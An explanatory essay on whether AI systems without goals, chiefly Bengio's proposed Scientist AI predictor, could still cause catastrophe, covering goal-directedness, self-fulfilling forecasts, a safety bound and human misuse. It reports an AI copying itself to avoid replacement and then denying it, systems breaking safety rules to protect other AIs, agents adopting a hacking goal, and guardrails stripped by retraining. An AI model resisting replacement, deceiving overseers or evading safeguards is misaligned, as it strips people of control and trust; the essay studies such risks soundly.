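# Catastrophic harm from capable AI systems that have no goals of their own

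## What it means for an AI system to have no goals

Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe concern systems that pursue goals. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to do both, and to treat people who might correct it or shut it down as obstacles. If the danger comes entirely from goals, an intelligent system without them should be safe however capable it becomes. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads the best-known attempt to design such a system. His "Scientist AI" would only estimate how probable statements are.

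Whether an AI system with no goals would be safe depends partly on what counts as a goal and partly on what people mean when they say catastrophe requires one.

### Intelligence, affordances and goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by three properties, each a matter of degree. One is intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge, including by reasoning. Another is affordances, the actions open to a system and so its capacity to change the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances because they cannot move. Real patients can usually still move their eyes and spell out messages that way. A question-answering machine is in much the same position, since it cannot act but people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues accept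 that even an AI confined to an isolated computer keeps some affordances, because its operators interact with it.

Goal-directedness, the remaining property, means preferring some outcomes in the world to others and selecting outputs to bring them about. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Bengio and colleagues describe this preference as breaking a symmetry. An engineer could flip one sign in the program and get an equally expert player that works towards its own checkmate. The two versions would differ only in an arbitrary choice of which outcome to favour, and a system needs some lasting record of that choice to keep pursuing the outcome.

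A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Training it on log likelihood means scoring it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct category. Suppose that 30% of chest scans with a certain appearance come from patients with a tumour. If the classifier reports a probability q of a tumour, its expected score is 0.3 log q + 0.7 log(1 − q), which peaks at the true frequency, q = 0.3. The classifier therefore has no preference between the answers whose sign could be flipped. If the engineers count every tumour case double, the expected score becomes 0.6 log q + 0.7 log(1 − q), which peaks at 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, so the classifier does best by overstating the probability of a tumour. On the 2025 account, this classifier does have a preference. The preference is slight and the resulting false alarms are not a frightening prospect, but the example suggests that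 a small change in training is enough to move a system away from the goal-free end of the scale.

Language models move along the scale of goal-directedness partway through training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of human text. Bengio and colleagues consider the model at this stage, like an ordinary classifier, not goal-directed. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests and good replies. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. This step selects outputs for their effect on the world, namely the reaction of the person reading them.

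The raw model is not a clear example of a system without goals either. If a prompt describes someone with an aim, the model produces what such a person might have written, so a goal can enter through the input. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a model plausibly picks up human drives such as self-preservation, which no designer specified, by learning to continue human writing. *AI Safety* (2026) offers this as a possible explanation of why some systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, which is hard to explain as an attempt to do what a user asked.

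A goal-free system is one in which neither training nor any search inside the system selects outputs for their effects on the world. How to check this is less clear. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) reports that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted, so it uses a loose cluster of features, including acting as if pursuing an objective. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a thing has goals when treating it as though it had them is a reliable way to predict it, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) finds this increasingly useful for AI agents. The paper rejects the claim that only the human operator has goals, citing a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

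If Dennett is right, nobody can determine whether a system has goals by looking inside it before release. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the strong form of that view because engineers do succeed in designing agents on purpose. It finds a weaker form more plausible, on which nobody can be sure in advance that a system will *not* turn out to be an agent. Even the weaker form is a problem for proposals to build goal-free systems, because their design is meant to provide that assurance.

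Most frontier systems of 2026 are neither goal-free nor close to it. Developers train them with reinforcement learning and run them as agents that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that agency gives systems abilities that passive ones lack, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names the economic pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver towards autonomy. Narrow goal-free systems, such as weather models, are old and common, but a general-purpose one is mainly a proposal or a component of a larger system. Scientist AI is both a proposal and a component. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives only a set of requirements, not a finished algorithm, for one stage of its data preparation. The paper also places the goal-free predictor inside a scaffold, ordinary code that calls the predictor and supplies whatever agency the job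 needs, so the system as a whole can have goals.

### What a predictor puts out

A predictor of this kind takes a question with its context, X, and a candidate answer, Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. For example, X might describe a town's flood defences and tomorrow's expected river level, Y might be the statement that the levee will hold, and the output might be 0.93. In the 2025 design, the predictor calculates this probability by averaging over many competing theories, giving more weight to those that fit the data better and those that can be stated more briefly. It does not recommend anything. It keeps no memory between questions, so it returns the same probability each time it is given the same question.

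A system without goals can still affect what people do. If it gives a 0.93 probability that a town is safe, the mayor may let residents stay home, but if it gives 0.6, the mayor sends buses to evacuate them. Bengio and colleagues accept that an oracle, an older name for a machine that only answers questions, affects the world through its users' decisions, and that one could even view it as an agent in that indirect sense.

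A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose depositors trust a predictor's estimate of whether their bank will fail this week. If the estimate is 2%, they leave their money in the bank and it survives. If the estimate is 95%, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Either forecast would be accurate once depositors had read it, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the predictor gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor to assume that its answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. This removes the forecast's effect from the calculation, but depositors can still read the real forecast and act on it.

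Training could introduce goals if it rewarded a predictor for being right over the long run, because the predictor could score well either by forecasting better or by making the world easier to forecast. *From AGI to ASI* observes that an oracle built only to minimise its future prediction error has an implicit incentive to control events, and to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. The 2026 version of Scientist AI is meant to remove that incentive by learning from a fixed body of data, with no reward that depends on what happens after anyone uses a prediction. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested". It has no stake in what the mayor decides, but it affects the town in the same way as any other source the mayor believes.

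### How much harm counts

Writers on global risk disagree about how much harm counts as a catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, reports one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of deaths amounting to 10% of the world's population. With about eight billion people alive, the second death toll is roughly eighty times the first. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, meets the lower threshold but not the higher. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also uses a figure of about 10%, but applies it to people affected rather than killed, and adds that recovery must remain possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "civilizational devastation", as summarised in *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, requires the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall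 in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

The less strict standard is enough for asking whether goals matter. A catastrophe here means at least tens of millions of deaths, or a collapse of economic and political order that lasts at least a decade.

An existential catastrophe is worse in kind than other catastrophes because humanity either goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential, which need not involve any deaths. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, distinguishes endurable disasters, which people can recover from or cope with, from terminal ones, which kill their victims or cripple them permanently. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an inescapable dystopia. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that Ord leaves the exact threshold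 vague, though he requires the loss of the greater part of humanity's potential. Ten million deaths in a year would be a catastrophe but almost certainly not an existential one. A claim about an AI system's goals might therefore hold for existential catastrophes but not for lesser ones.

### Three readings of the claim

"Catastrophe requires goals" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it are often defending one and attacking another.

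Reading A is that no AI catastrophe can happen unless the AI has goals of its own. It is the strongest reading and the easiest to test, since one credible counterexample would refute it. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three proposed pathways from AI to global catastrophe: more destructive warfare, faster development of other dangerous technologies, and loss of control of an autonomous system that outthinks people. The first two are candidate counterexamples, because only the third requires the AI to have goals of its own. However, the third is also the pathway that researchers link most directly to extinction.

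Reading B is narrower. It says that people can lose control to a hostile or resistant AI, one that works against attempts to stop it, only if the AI has goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim. They write that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, which are mostly those of rogue agents, and that eliminating any one would "mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk", which allows for exceptions. They do not hold reading A, since the same paper warns that people could use a Scientist AI to design bioweapons.

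On reading C, catastrophic harm requires somebody's goals, whether a machine's or a person's. A terrorist who causes such harm with a goal-free tool is a counterexample to reading A but not to reading C. However, somebody may want something from every tool in use, in which case reading C may rule nothing out.

The readings lead to different practical advice. Only A supports the claim that removing an AI's goals removes the danger. On B, removing them protects against one danger, possibly the worst. C by itself gives no assurance that a machine without goals is safe, because the people around it still have goals.

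### Four routes without goals

A system with no goals of its own could still contribute to catastrophe in at least four ways.

- A predictor gives a wrong answer with high confidence and a great many people act on it at once, as when a navigation app sends a whole line of cars down the same flooded road.
- A system gives hazardous knowledge to anyone who asks, in the way that a good manual on locks serves the burglar as well as the householder.
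- A human operator supplies the goal and uses the predictor to pursue it, like a tenant who asks at every turn of a negotiation which reply is likeliest to make the landlord give in, and then sends that reply.
- People come to rely on a system so widely that they lose the ability to do without it or overrule it, as in an office where software has kept the accounts for so long that nobody can check them by hand.

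Existing classifications divide the threats slightly differently. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* sorts catastrophic threats into intentional, accidental, structural and agentic, and only the agentic kind depends on the AI's own goals. Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and treat accidents as making the other kinds more likely and more severe. Listing confident error as a separate route gives accidents more weight than that, but doesn't settle whether an honest mistake could be large enough to cause catastrophic harm by itself. In practice the routes will overlap, since an operator with bad intentions also wants hazardous knowledge and may act on a confident error. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues excluded honest mistakes, human misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor from their safety argument, so three of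 the four routes would remain even if that argument is entirely right.

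## The view that only AI with goals threatens catastrophe

### Why an adversary is worse than an accident

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts AI systems that seek power with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up but passive, whereas an AI system that seeks power would work against attempts to stop it, perhaps more intelligently than the people making them.

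People have longer to get their response right when the source of harm has no goals. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, workers hurriedly built a concrete shelter over the ruined reactor. The shelter decayed, and thirty years later engineers slid a better one over it. They had time to improve on a poor first attempt because radioactive caesium does not try to escape. An AI system that wanted to keep running might copy itself to other computers in the first week, and a second attempt to contain it would then be too late.

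Experiments provide some evidence of this kind of resistance. Bengio's talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) describes a test by the evaluation group Apollo Research in which an AI system found in its input files that a new version was going to replace it. The system planned to copy itself into the new version's place and ran the command to do so. When a human asked what had happened, it claimed not to know. This was a controlled experiment, and the system did not actually escape. Bengio worries that more capable systems will be harder to catch, partly because they will have read the research papers on how to contain them.

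In the same talk, Bengio says that a small mistake by an AI system might kill somebody, but that getting rid of humanity would take a great many actions, coordinated over a long period and perhaps across many AI systems. For this reason, he thinks intention to harm is the crucial danger.

The argument gives a good reason why people might never recover from a hostile AI, but a weaker reason to think that nothing else could kill tens of millions. The 1918 influenza killed that many people without having goals. Resistance to countermeasures does not strictly require a goal either, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, though evolution is slow and cannot plan ahead. A person can also be the adversary and use a tool that has no goals.

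### Three properties needed together

Reading B turns the adversary argument into a claim about necessary conditions. Bengio and colleagues credit the AI researcher David Krueger and the physicist Max Tegmark with the idea that loss of control requires intelligence, affordances and goals together.

Each property suggests its own safeguard. Developers can limit a system's knowledge to one field, so that a system limited to protein chemistry, for example, has no information about the possibility of being switched off. They can also restrict the actions open to it, or allow it to plan only a short way ahead. These limits all make the system less useful, which is a problem if companies are competing to sell useful systems.

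Bengio concentrates on goals partly because he doubts anyone will stop AI from becoming more capable. If capability keeps growing, technical work can still change the outcome by targeting intention. A predictor could then know as much as an agent and forecast the effects of an action just as well, without preferring any of those effects.

In the talk, Bengio makes a stronger claim than the paper does, that "all of the loss of control scenarios" arise with AI systems that seek goals. This rules out people losing control to a system without goals, for example by coming to depend on it, which the paper's "most categories" allows. The stronger claim is still about loss of control, so it is a form of reading B.

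### Training with no stake in the outcome

Reading B is useful in practice only if someone can build an intelligent system without goals and have good reason to believe they have succeeded. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was now "very confident" that this is possible. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the argument in detail, starting with the data.

To keep the predictor from picking up human drives, Bengio and colleagues would first convert human text into records that are true or false. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", the record states that the applicant said this. Whether the applicant really agrees is a separate statement, whose probability the predictor has to estimate. If the method works, the predictor learns, as a fact about applicants, that they often say such things because they want the job. It should learn about self-preservation in the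 same way, as something that explains what people write. The design does not start from an existing language model because such a model would already have picked up habits from human text.

The predictor is trained to match the posterior, the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the same prior assumptions and the same fixed data. Training reduces a score, the loss, which is zero only when every answer matches the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on those assumptions and data and never on the effects the answers would have, though an honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong.

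The third requirement is consequence-invariant training. No part of the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of deploying its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes in the world, as well as some practices that look like ordinary quality control. Suppose a city tries ten versions of a traffic predictor for a month and keeps the one with the smallest errors. One version's forecasts might send most drivers down the same road every morning, which makes traffic easy to forecast. The city would then keep that version partly because of its effect on drivers, even though nobody intended this.

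Under the rule, the city would have to use data fixed in advance to choose between the versions. It could record what happened on the roads and use the records to train a later predictor, but not to choose the current one. The rule would be awkward for a business to follow strictly, because a company that abandons a predictor when customers dislike its forecasts, and designs the next one to please them better, is also selecting for consequences, though more slowly.

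### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

An AI could develop goals even if training never rewards it for pursuing them. Training starts from random settings and involves further chance, so it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because dangerous predictors are rare among the possible predictors and training contains no signal that leads to one.

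They consider a predictor behind a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the odds of some specified harm compared with saying nothing. If the chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the odds rise about tenfold. The system withholds the answer if that exceeds the permitted increase. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, deploying it would raise the odds of the harm above a set limit. They measure safety by the posterior, meaning the probabilities given the data, rather than by what is actually true, so a hazard that the data gave no reason to expect does not count.

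The argument then has three steps, which the paper labels S1 to S3.

- **S1.** The harm requires many errors that fit together, or very large ones. Suppose a plot needs twenty separate answers, each of which an accurate guardrail would block. The predictor must underestimate the harm all twenty times. If it did so independently one time in ten, the chance of all twenty errors would be one in 10^20.
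- **S2.** Few predictors make such a pattern of errors, and this is true at every level of loss. A random predictor is very bad at forecasting, but being bad at forecasting is not the same as being wrong in exactly the ways that a plot requires.
- **S3.** Training does not favour the few that do. It favours predictors with lower loss, and since nothing in the process rewards the harm, any tendency to pick out dangerous predictors would be accidental.

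The paper groups predictors into bands with similar loss because training changes them so much that comparing trained predictors with random ones in general would reveal very little. For example, almost every well-trained network can predict French text, while almost no random network can. This ability lowers the loss, so it should be common among predictors in a low-loss band, however they reached that loss. A disposition to help with a plot doesn't lower the loss, so it should stay rare.

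The result is a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band when predictors are produced by random initialisation. C_bad is the largest factor by which the actual training process can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share in each band is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall share is a weighted average of the shares in the bands, so it cannot exceed this product however training distributes its results among them.

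Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three loss bands, and that under random initialisation the dangerous share is one in a billion at high loss, one in ten billion at medium loss and one in a trillion at low loss. R_shell is the largest of these, one in a billion. If training can multiply the share by at most 50, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in 20 million. If training can multiply it by a million, the bound rises to one in a thousand, and if by a billion, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing.

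The conclusion therefore depends on the values of C_bad and R_shell, which the proof does not establish. The theorem assumes a limit on C_bad, and the case for a small R_shell rests on an argument about how many errors a plot would need rather than on a measurement. A critic can reject either assumption without finding a mistake in the proof, though anyone who accepts both should accept the conclusion.

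S1 is strongest when errors are independent. But a network that consistently rounded small risks down to zero could fail all twenty checks because of that one error, which is much more likely to arise by chance than a plot is. Bengio and colleagues define danger by the harm a predictor would cause, whatever produced the errors, so networks like this one belong in R_shell. To deal with approximation errors, they propose using wider safety margins and withholding more answers, which should help but also makes the predictor less useful.

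Training might also favour something like a planner inside the network, because a system that can plan is better at predicting people who plan. When Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of the 2025 paper on LessWrong, a discussion site, a reader warned that this knowledge could "jump the gap", meaning that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might draw an analogy to itself and start deceiving. The 2026 paper replies that a hidden planner would have to either reveal itself in the system's plain-language explanations, where auditors could find it, or keep making coordinated errors, which would raise the loss. The second half of the reply seems weaker if safety checks are a tiny fraction of the training questions, because a predictor could be badly wrong on one question in a million and still have a very low average loss. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network could hold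 beliefs it cannot put into words, which would never appear in an explanation.

### Classifier or agent?

The same LessWrong reader doubted that "goal-free" describes the model. The 2025 paper contrasts a chess program with a classifier, but an engineer could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. If someone plays the move it rates highest, the classifier becomes a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed and people just call its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". If the label decides whether a system is an agent, removing a model's goals might only mean describing it differently.

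Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the 2025 paper who posts on LessWrong as mattmacdermott, replied that its arguments represent Bengio's views more than his own. In his version, the likelihood of a dangerous agent depends on how people train a system. The risk is higher when the training signal depends more on outcomes, when those outcomes count over a longer period, when the feedback between the system and the world is tighter, and when that feedback passes through more of the world.

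MacDermott's ranking runs roughly as follows:

- At the top is a system trained on something like a company's share price, taking many actions a second for years. A competent system trained this way is almost certain to be a powerful agent.
- Many steps down is the reinforcement learning used on language models at the time of the exchange. It also rewards outcomes, but over shorter periods and with less contact with the outside world.
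- At the bottom is a system whose training score depends directly on its outputs and not on anything they cause.

The chess classifier's place in this ranking depends on where its training labels come from, not on what its output is called. If they come from a fixed archive of games, training did not reward the classifier for causing wins, and it could be near the bottom. If they come from a program trained to win, the classifier has learned to copy an agent. It could then be close to an exception that MacDermott allows for, in which training a bottom-ranked system on the outputs of a top-ranked one can produce an agent.

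A second commenter went further and argued that a predictor is an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. mattmacdermott answered that a worrying agent's outputs depend on what people will do with them, because training has selected those outputs to cause a certain result, whereas an oracle's outputs follow a standard such as truth, which does not depend on anyone's response. Suppose the chess player announces that she will always play the move with the *lowest* rating. A system with the goal of making her win would now give the best move its lowest rating. The classifier would not change its ratings, so she would start losing. MacDermott set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, which are an awkward case because the true answer does depend on how people respond.

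I think this is the better of the two positions on whether the distinction exists, because the two chess systems behave differently when the player changes her rule. It does less to show that people can stay on the safe side of that distinction. The first reader agreed that training lies on a spectrum and that the proposals move systems away from agency, but doubted that builders can easily avoid creating an agent. Any consistent link between an oracle's answers and the world might be enough to create one, as when someone asks an oracle what code to put in a robot and then installs it. MacDermott agreed that people can turn an oracle into an agent by connecting it to the world in a feedback loop, and thought this could be as dangerous as long-term reinforcement learning.

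The reader's other doubt was about computing power. If goals help a system do difficult work such as curing cancer, a goal-free system needs more computing power to reach the same ability. If extra computing power also makes hidden agency more likely, some of the benefit disappears, and nobody in the discussion claimed to know the net effect. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make hidden agency less likely in Scientist AI, because it should bring the system closer to the posterior, where the honest answer is the only solution. Experiments could help settle the question.

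### What the guarantee leaves out

Even if the bound holds, it covers only harm that originates in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes, meaning uncoordinated errors that result from too little data or computing power. This is the route of confident error, and S1 explains that the bound cannot cover it because the argument applies only to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. If a million people act on one wrong answer, the predictor has still made only one mistake, so the bound does not cover the resulting harm.

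The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, which accounts for most of the danger from hazardous knowledge. Only the guardrail around the predictor refuses questions, so anyone who obtains the predictor alone can ask it anything. The guarantee doesn't cover attempts to get past the guardrail with specially written questions either, a problem the paper leaves for future work.

A third exclusion is the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, where an operator supplies the goals. An operator can get a plan from an honest predictor by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to succeed.

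The last exclusion, several predictors interacting, only partly matches the remaining route, widespread reliance. If two banks each use a predictor to decide whether to lend to the other, each predictor could be safe on its own, yet together they could still halt lending. But widespread reliance can cause harm even with a single predictor that is accurate, properly guarded and used by well-intentioned people. The bound does not cover that harm either, because it comes from people losing the ability to manage without the system.

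Bengio acknowledges most of this. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said that the guarantee is against an AI doing something bad "of its own accord" and does not stop bad people from using the AI. Somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He also said that a small group using AI to seize lasting power over everyone else is now probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. To address the danger from people, he proposes a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

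## The view that dangerous knowledge and human purposes are enough

Bengio sees human misuse as the problem that remains when an AI system has no goals of its own. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), thinks the fundamental issue is the enormous power that superintelligence would give somebody, more than whether the AI or a person wields it. A superintelligent system is one far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Nielsen considers an AI takeover plausible, but treats it as one case of a more general danger. He had already argued in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that superintelligence would be dangerous even if it remained purely a tool.

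### Dangerous truths next to useful ones

The argument begins with the claim that deep understanding is dual use, meaning that it serves both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) makes the same point about biology. Some gene therapies use modified viruses as carriers, and researchers who want a safe carrier have to learn what controls its spread and side effects. That knowledge can often be used to increase them as well as reduce them.

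Nielsen concedes that this is a rule of thumb. He thinks that whether deeper understanding tends to produce more good than harm is an empirical question about the universe, which logic cannot settle.

If he is right about dual use, a system built to find out what is true will find dangerous truths along with useful ones, even if it has no goals of its own. A perfectly honest predictor could predict which changes make a virus deadlier for the same reason that it could predict which make it harmless.

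The most dangerous knowledge would be what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", technologies so cheap and simple that almost anyone could use them to kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of any. If they exist, human scientists might take centuries to find them, or never find them, but Nielsen fears that superintelligent systems would find them quickly.

Nielsen thinks guardrails, the obvious answer, are unstable. People who want a system that understands reality have a fixed target, but those who want a safe one must first agree on which truths it should withhold. An army, a drug company and an open-source group will draw that line in different places. Guardrails can also be cheap to remove. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. A careful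 developer therefore protects people only from its own system.

Nielsen compares aligning an AI system to making matches safe. Americans protect themselves from fire mainly through building codes, materials, alarms and fire brigades rather than safer matches. He cites an estimate that these measures cost $273 billion in 2014 and that fires still caused $55 billion in losses. He wants similar safeguards outside AI systems, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. He also thinks alignment work brings the danger closer, because well-behaved AI is easier to sell.

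The case against guardrails is strongest for models that anyone can download. If only a few companies could build the most capable systems, governments might supervise them much as they supervise uranium enrichment plants. Nielsen answers that AI consists mostly of ideas, which spread, and that systems that now take huge resources to build will become cheap.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The idea of a recipe for ruin resembles an older idea that does not depend on AI. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

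His main example is an alternative history in which a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but physicists learned this only by investigating. In the alternative history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have kept quiet, but others would have had the same idea. He could have urged colleagues not to publish, but to persuade them he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. Even if a government had closed every physics department, glass would still have been available.

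Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation again means the death of 15% of the world's population, or something as bad.

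Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. Its attacks killed dozens of people rather than millions. Nielsen worries that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

Even a small residual could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. In a world of eight billion that is at least 8,000 people, and if one in twenty of them destroyed a city, 400 cities would be gone without any coordination between attackers. A technology that is harder to use can still be a black ball if it does more damage. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years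 if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions.

Reducing the number of dangerous people would help less than one might expect. Suppose devastation requires somewhere between one and 100,000 willing people, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people reduces it by about 0.3 of a factor of ten. Since the range covers five factors of ten, the chance of devastation falls by only about 6 percentage points. Bostrom reasons in the same way and suggests a reduction in risk of 5% or 10%. He concludes that only far stronger policing and global governance would give general protection, though he does not judge overall whether they would be worth their own dangers.

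Some of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes require no malice. Technology might give frightened states a strong reason to strike first, or give billions of people a reason to do something slightly harmful. It might also carry a danger that careful people overlook. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed would contribute nothing turned out to be potent fuel. Bostrom considers it lucky that the error was in this calculation and not in the earlier one showing that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

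Nielsen acknowledges that his recipe for ruin is more extreme than Bostrom's black ball because it must be cheap and easy to make, which a black ball need not be. A catastrophe that kills tens of millions of people requires only Bostrom's weaker version.

### A generator that is also a bomb

Dangerous knowledge could get out even if the person asking meant well and the model made no mistake. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The design works, he puts the plans online, and soon the world has clean, cheap power. But the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb, and people will eventually work this out. He never thought to ask the model about bombs, though it would have answered correctly.

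The scenario does involve harmful human purposes, since somebody still has to build the bomb. But the person who released the knowledge meant no harm, and a filter for suspicious requests would have had nothing to block.

The scenario rests on two premises. The first is that nobody can take back information after sharing it. Some people propose making AI safer by limiting it to actions that people can undo, but such an AI could not share information, so it would be of little use. The second is that users do not know which questions to ask. Wentworth argues that telling them to be more careful would not solve this, because the main reason to build powerful AI is to get help with problems too complicated for people. Those are the problems whose dangers people are least likely to notice.

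One commenter doubted that a text predictor could design a working reactor, but argued that it might make matters worse if it could. If 99% of the people able to invent such a reactor saw the danger and kept quiet, while the other 1% missed it and published, a model trained to continue published text would imitate the 1%, because the others would have published nothing for it to learn from.

Another commenter objected that nobody claims tools are harmless, since no sensible person gives a knife to a baby. The usual argument for tool AI is that a tool does not optimise against people, which removes one class of danger. This is close to reading B, and Wentworth did not dispute it. His concern was who has to catch the remaining dangers.

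Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft that had identical, adjacent levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. Designers who deal with a hazard risk getting it wrong once, whereas leaving it to users creates a risk at every use. Suppose users overlook a catastrophic hazard once in a million requests. After a million requests, the chance that they have missed at least one is about 63%, and after five million it is over 99%. A safeguard with a 10% chance of a fatal design flaw carries a much higher risk at first, but the risk stays at 10% because a sound design works every time.

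The commenter thought this too pessimistic, because accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technologies. If the chance of disaster were 1% a year for a decade and then halved every decade, the expected number of disasters over all future time would be only 0.2. This is a fair reply to the claim that disaster is inevitable, but people usually make technologies safer by studying accidents, which works only if they can recover from the early ones. Nobody could recall the generator plans after the first bomb the way a car maker recalls a model after the first crashes.

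Bengio's guardrail is the kind of safeguard Wentworth wants, because it would estimate the harm from releasing the plans even if the user didn't mention bombs. But it would help only where operators leave it in place, so Nielsen's objection still applies.

### Planning in the human half

Wentworth's user has no plan to gain power, but other users might. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems with three features: advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and strategic awareness, meaning a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Even if a catastrophe requires all three, a person can supply the planning and strategic awareness, while an AI system with neither supplies superhuman skill.

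The computer worm Stuxnet, which most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, had no aims of its own when it damaged Iranian centrifuges. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years preparing the attack. An intelligence agency could use a much more capable system in the same way, to break into foreign networks and manipulate public opinion, while its officers decided when to act and when to hide. If those officers gained permanent power over everyone else, humanity as a whole would have lost control of its future, even though a few people would still have that control.

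Whether people or an AI do the planning affects how others might stop the harm, even if the officers and their software together form a system with goals. Officers can direct only a limited number of systems at once, a limit an autonomous AI would not have. Officers also leave behind orders, budgets and potential witnesses. However, the human-directed danger could come first, because it does not require AI that can plan for itself. This head start matters less in 2026, when frontier systems already plan and carry out long tasks, but their operators can still decide the strategy themselves.

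### Whether recipes for ruin exist

Much of the position depends on whether cheap and easy means of mass destruction exist, which nobody knows. Nielsen lists four hopes: that no such recipes exist, that AI could not find them, that guardrails would stop people from learning them, and that nobody who learned one would be willing and able to use it. He strongly doubts all four, but any one of them, if true, would prevent this kind of disaster. If each hope had an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the chance of all four failing would be one in sixteen.

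Bostrom does not claim that his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, names a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, on which people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger government. No ordinary test can decide between the two, including trials of how much today's models help novices, because the hypotheses concern every technology that anyone could ever invent. A working recipe for a civilisation-ending technology would be strong evidence for Bostrom's hypothesis, but publishing it would create the danger. People therefore rely on intuition, which Nielsen thinks depends on their field, so that a physicist who has studied chain reactions expects more unpleasant surprises from nature than an economist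 does.

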